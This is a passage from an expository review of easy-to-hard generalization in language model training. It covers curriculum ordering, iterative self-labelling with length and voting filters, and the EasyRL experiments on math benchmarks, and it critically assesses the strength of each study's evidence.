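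Measuring transfer to harder problems requires a comparison with an untrained agent or one trained on the harder problems, because harder problems lower almost any agent's score. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that trained agents did worse on Sokoban puzzles that had more boxes than the training puzzles, but this drop alone doesn't show that transfer failed.

### Whether order helps within the easy levels

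A curriculum and easy-only training can be combined. In the five-level example, a developer could train on levels 1, 2 and 3 in that order, then test on levels 4 and 5. The control would use the same problems in random order for the same number of updates. To keep the test fair, the developer would need to choose checkpoints and settings using only levels 1 to 3.

Very few experiments come close to making this comparison. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training order on unseen harder levels. Parashar and colleagues found large gains on an unseen level in some cases, but the results varied widely between schedules. Except for Parashar and colleagues' tests on MATH, both teams used tasks in which harder problems mostly need more steps of a familiar kind.

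Kordi and colleagues trained on one difficulty group at a time, so their results don't cover a sequence of easy groups. They call it an open question whether a curriculum based on their scores would improve transfer. I consider the benefit of ordering easy problems unproven, especially for hard problems that require a new idea.

### Labels the model makes itself

A model that can solve problems slightly harder than its training examples can label those problems and train on them. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested how far repeated self-labelling can go. Their main model was a small transformer with 14 million parameters, trained from scratch:

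1. Train the model on millions of correctly labelled problems up to a certain length.
2. Generate 50,000 slightly harder problems, and use the model's answers as labels.
3. Where necessary, discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Train on the old and new examples together, drawing half of them from the newest set, and return to step 2.

| Task | Correct labels up to | Without filtering | With filtering |
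|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Nearly perfect at 100 digits | Not needed |
| Addition, normal order | 10 digits | Collapsed after a few rounds | Over 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 13.7% at 6 × 6 digits | Nearly perfect at 9 × 9 digits |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | Collapsed | Continued to 30 moves |

The failures come from errors that build up from round to round. If a model's accuracy on each new length is 98% of the accuracy of the labels it last trained on, 82% of its labels are right after 10 rounds, and only 18% are right after the 84 rounds needed to go from 16 to 100 digits. Keeping 90% of the labels right over 84 rounds would require a loss below about 0.13% per round. Addition with the last digit first works without filtering because each step uses only a small, fixed part of the input, so the model makes very few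 errors.

Lee and colleagues limited the build-up of errors with two filters that don't use the correct answers. A length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, because the models' mistakes on longer problems often left out digits or whole steps. For multiplication, a voting filter kept an answer only if at least four of five separately trained models agreed on it. Voting raised label accuracy for 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%.

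Voting works when the models make different mistakes, but it discards a lot of data. If each of the five models were independently right 31% of the time, at least four would be right on fewer than 4% of problems. Voting also can't catch a mistake that most of the models share. Many of the wrong answers that passed the vote were too short, which explains why combining the filters worked best for multiplication.

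The size of each step mattered too. Going straight from multiplying 5-digit numbers to multiplying 6-digit numbers worked poorly, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Addition and multiplication allow such small steps because the same procedure applies at every length. Competition mathematics has no such shared procedure, and a longer answer isn't necessarily better.

### Comparing the regimes on the same problems

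Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, compared three of the four kinds of training on one set of 20,000 mathematics problems. They kept the answers to the 2,000 easier problems and hid the answers to the 18,000 harder ones.

EasyRL first trains the model with GRPO on the labelled problems. The model then answers each unlabelled problem twice. If the answers match, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model reconsiders them, and EasyRL either accepts the new answer or saves the problem for a later round. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For the last column, the model's attempts were checked against the correct answers to all 20,000 problems.

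| Model | Untrained | Easy labels only | EasyRL, three rounds | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6% | 35.7% | 40.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5% | 43.3% | 50.6% | 49.5% |

Training on easy problems alone helped, but training with the model's own labels on harder problems helped more. This additional gain was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 23.6% with easy labels alone and 24.9% with EasyRL.

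These results are weak evidence that self-made labels are better than correct ones. The larger model's lead over training with all the answers was only 1.1 points, and two more correct answers on AIME would add more than that to the average. That model's average rose by 5.3 points between its first and third rounds, but 4.5 of those points came from eight more correct answers on the two smallest tests. The easy-only run also used a tenth as many problems, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity.

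Yu and colleagues also tried a version with a single round of labelling instead of a gradual move to harder problems. Across six benchmarks, including a science test, it averaged 1.6 points lower than the gradual version with the larger model and 2.2 points lower with the smaller one. A label-free method scored 44.3% on the mathematics benchmarks with the larger model, slightly more than easy-only training, so some of the improvement may have little to do with correct answers to easy problems.

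The training method also affects transfer. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems, and GRPO did best.

When a model trains only on easy problems, GRPO stops providing a training signal once the model always solves them, even if it still does badly on hard ones. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) looks for other training signals in problems that a model has already mastered.
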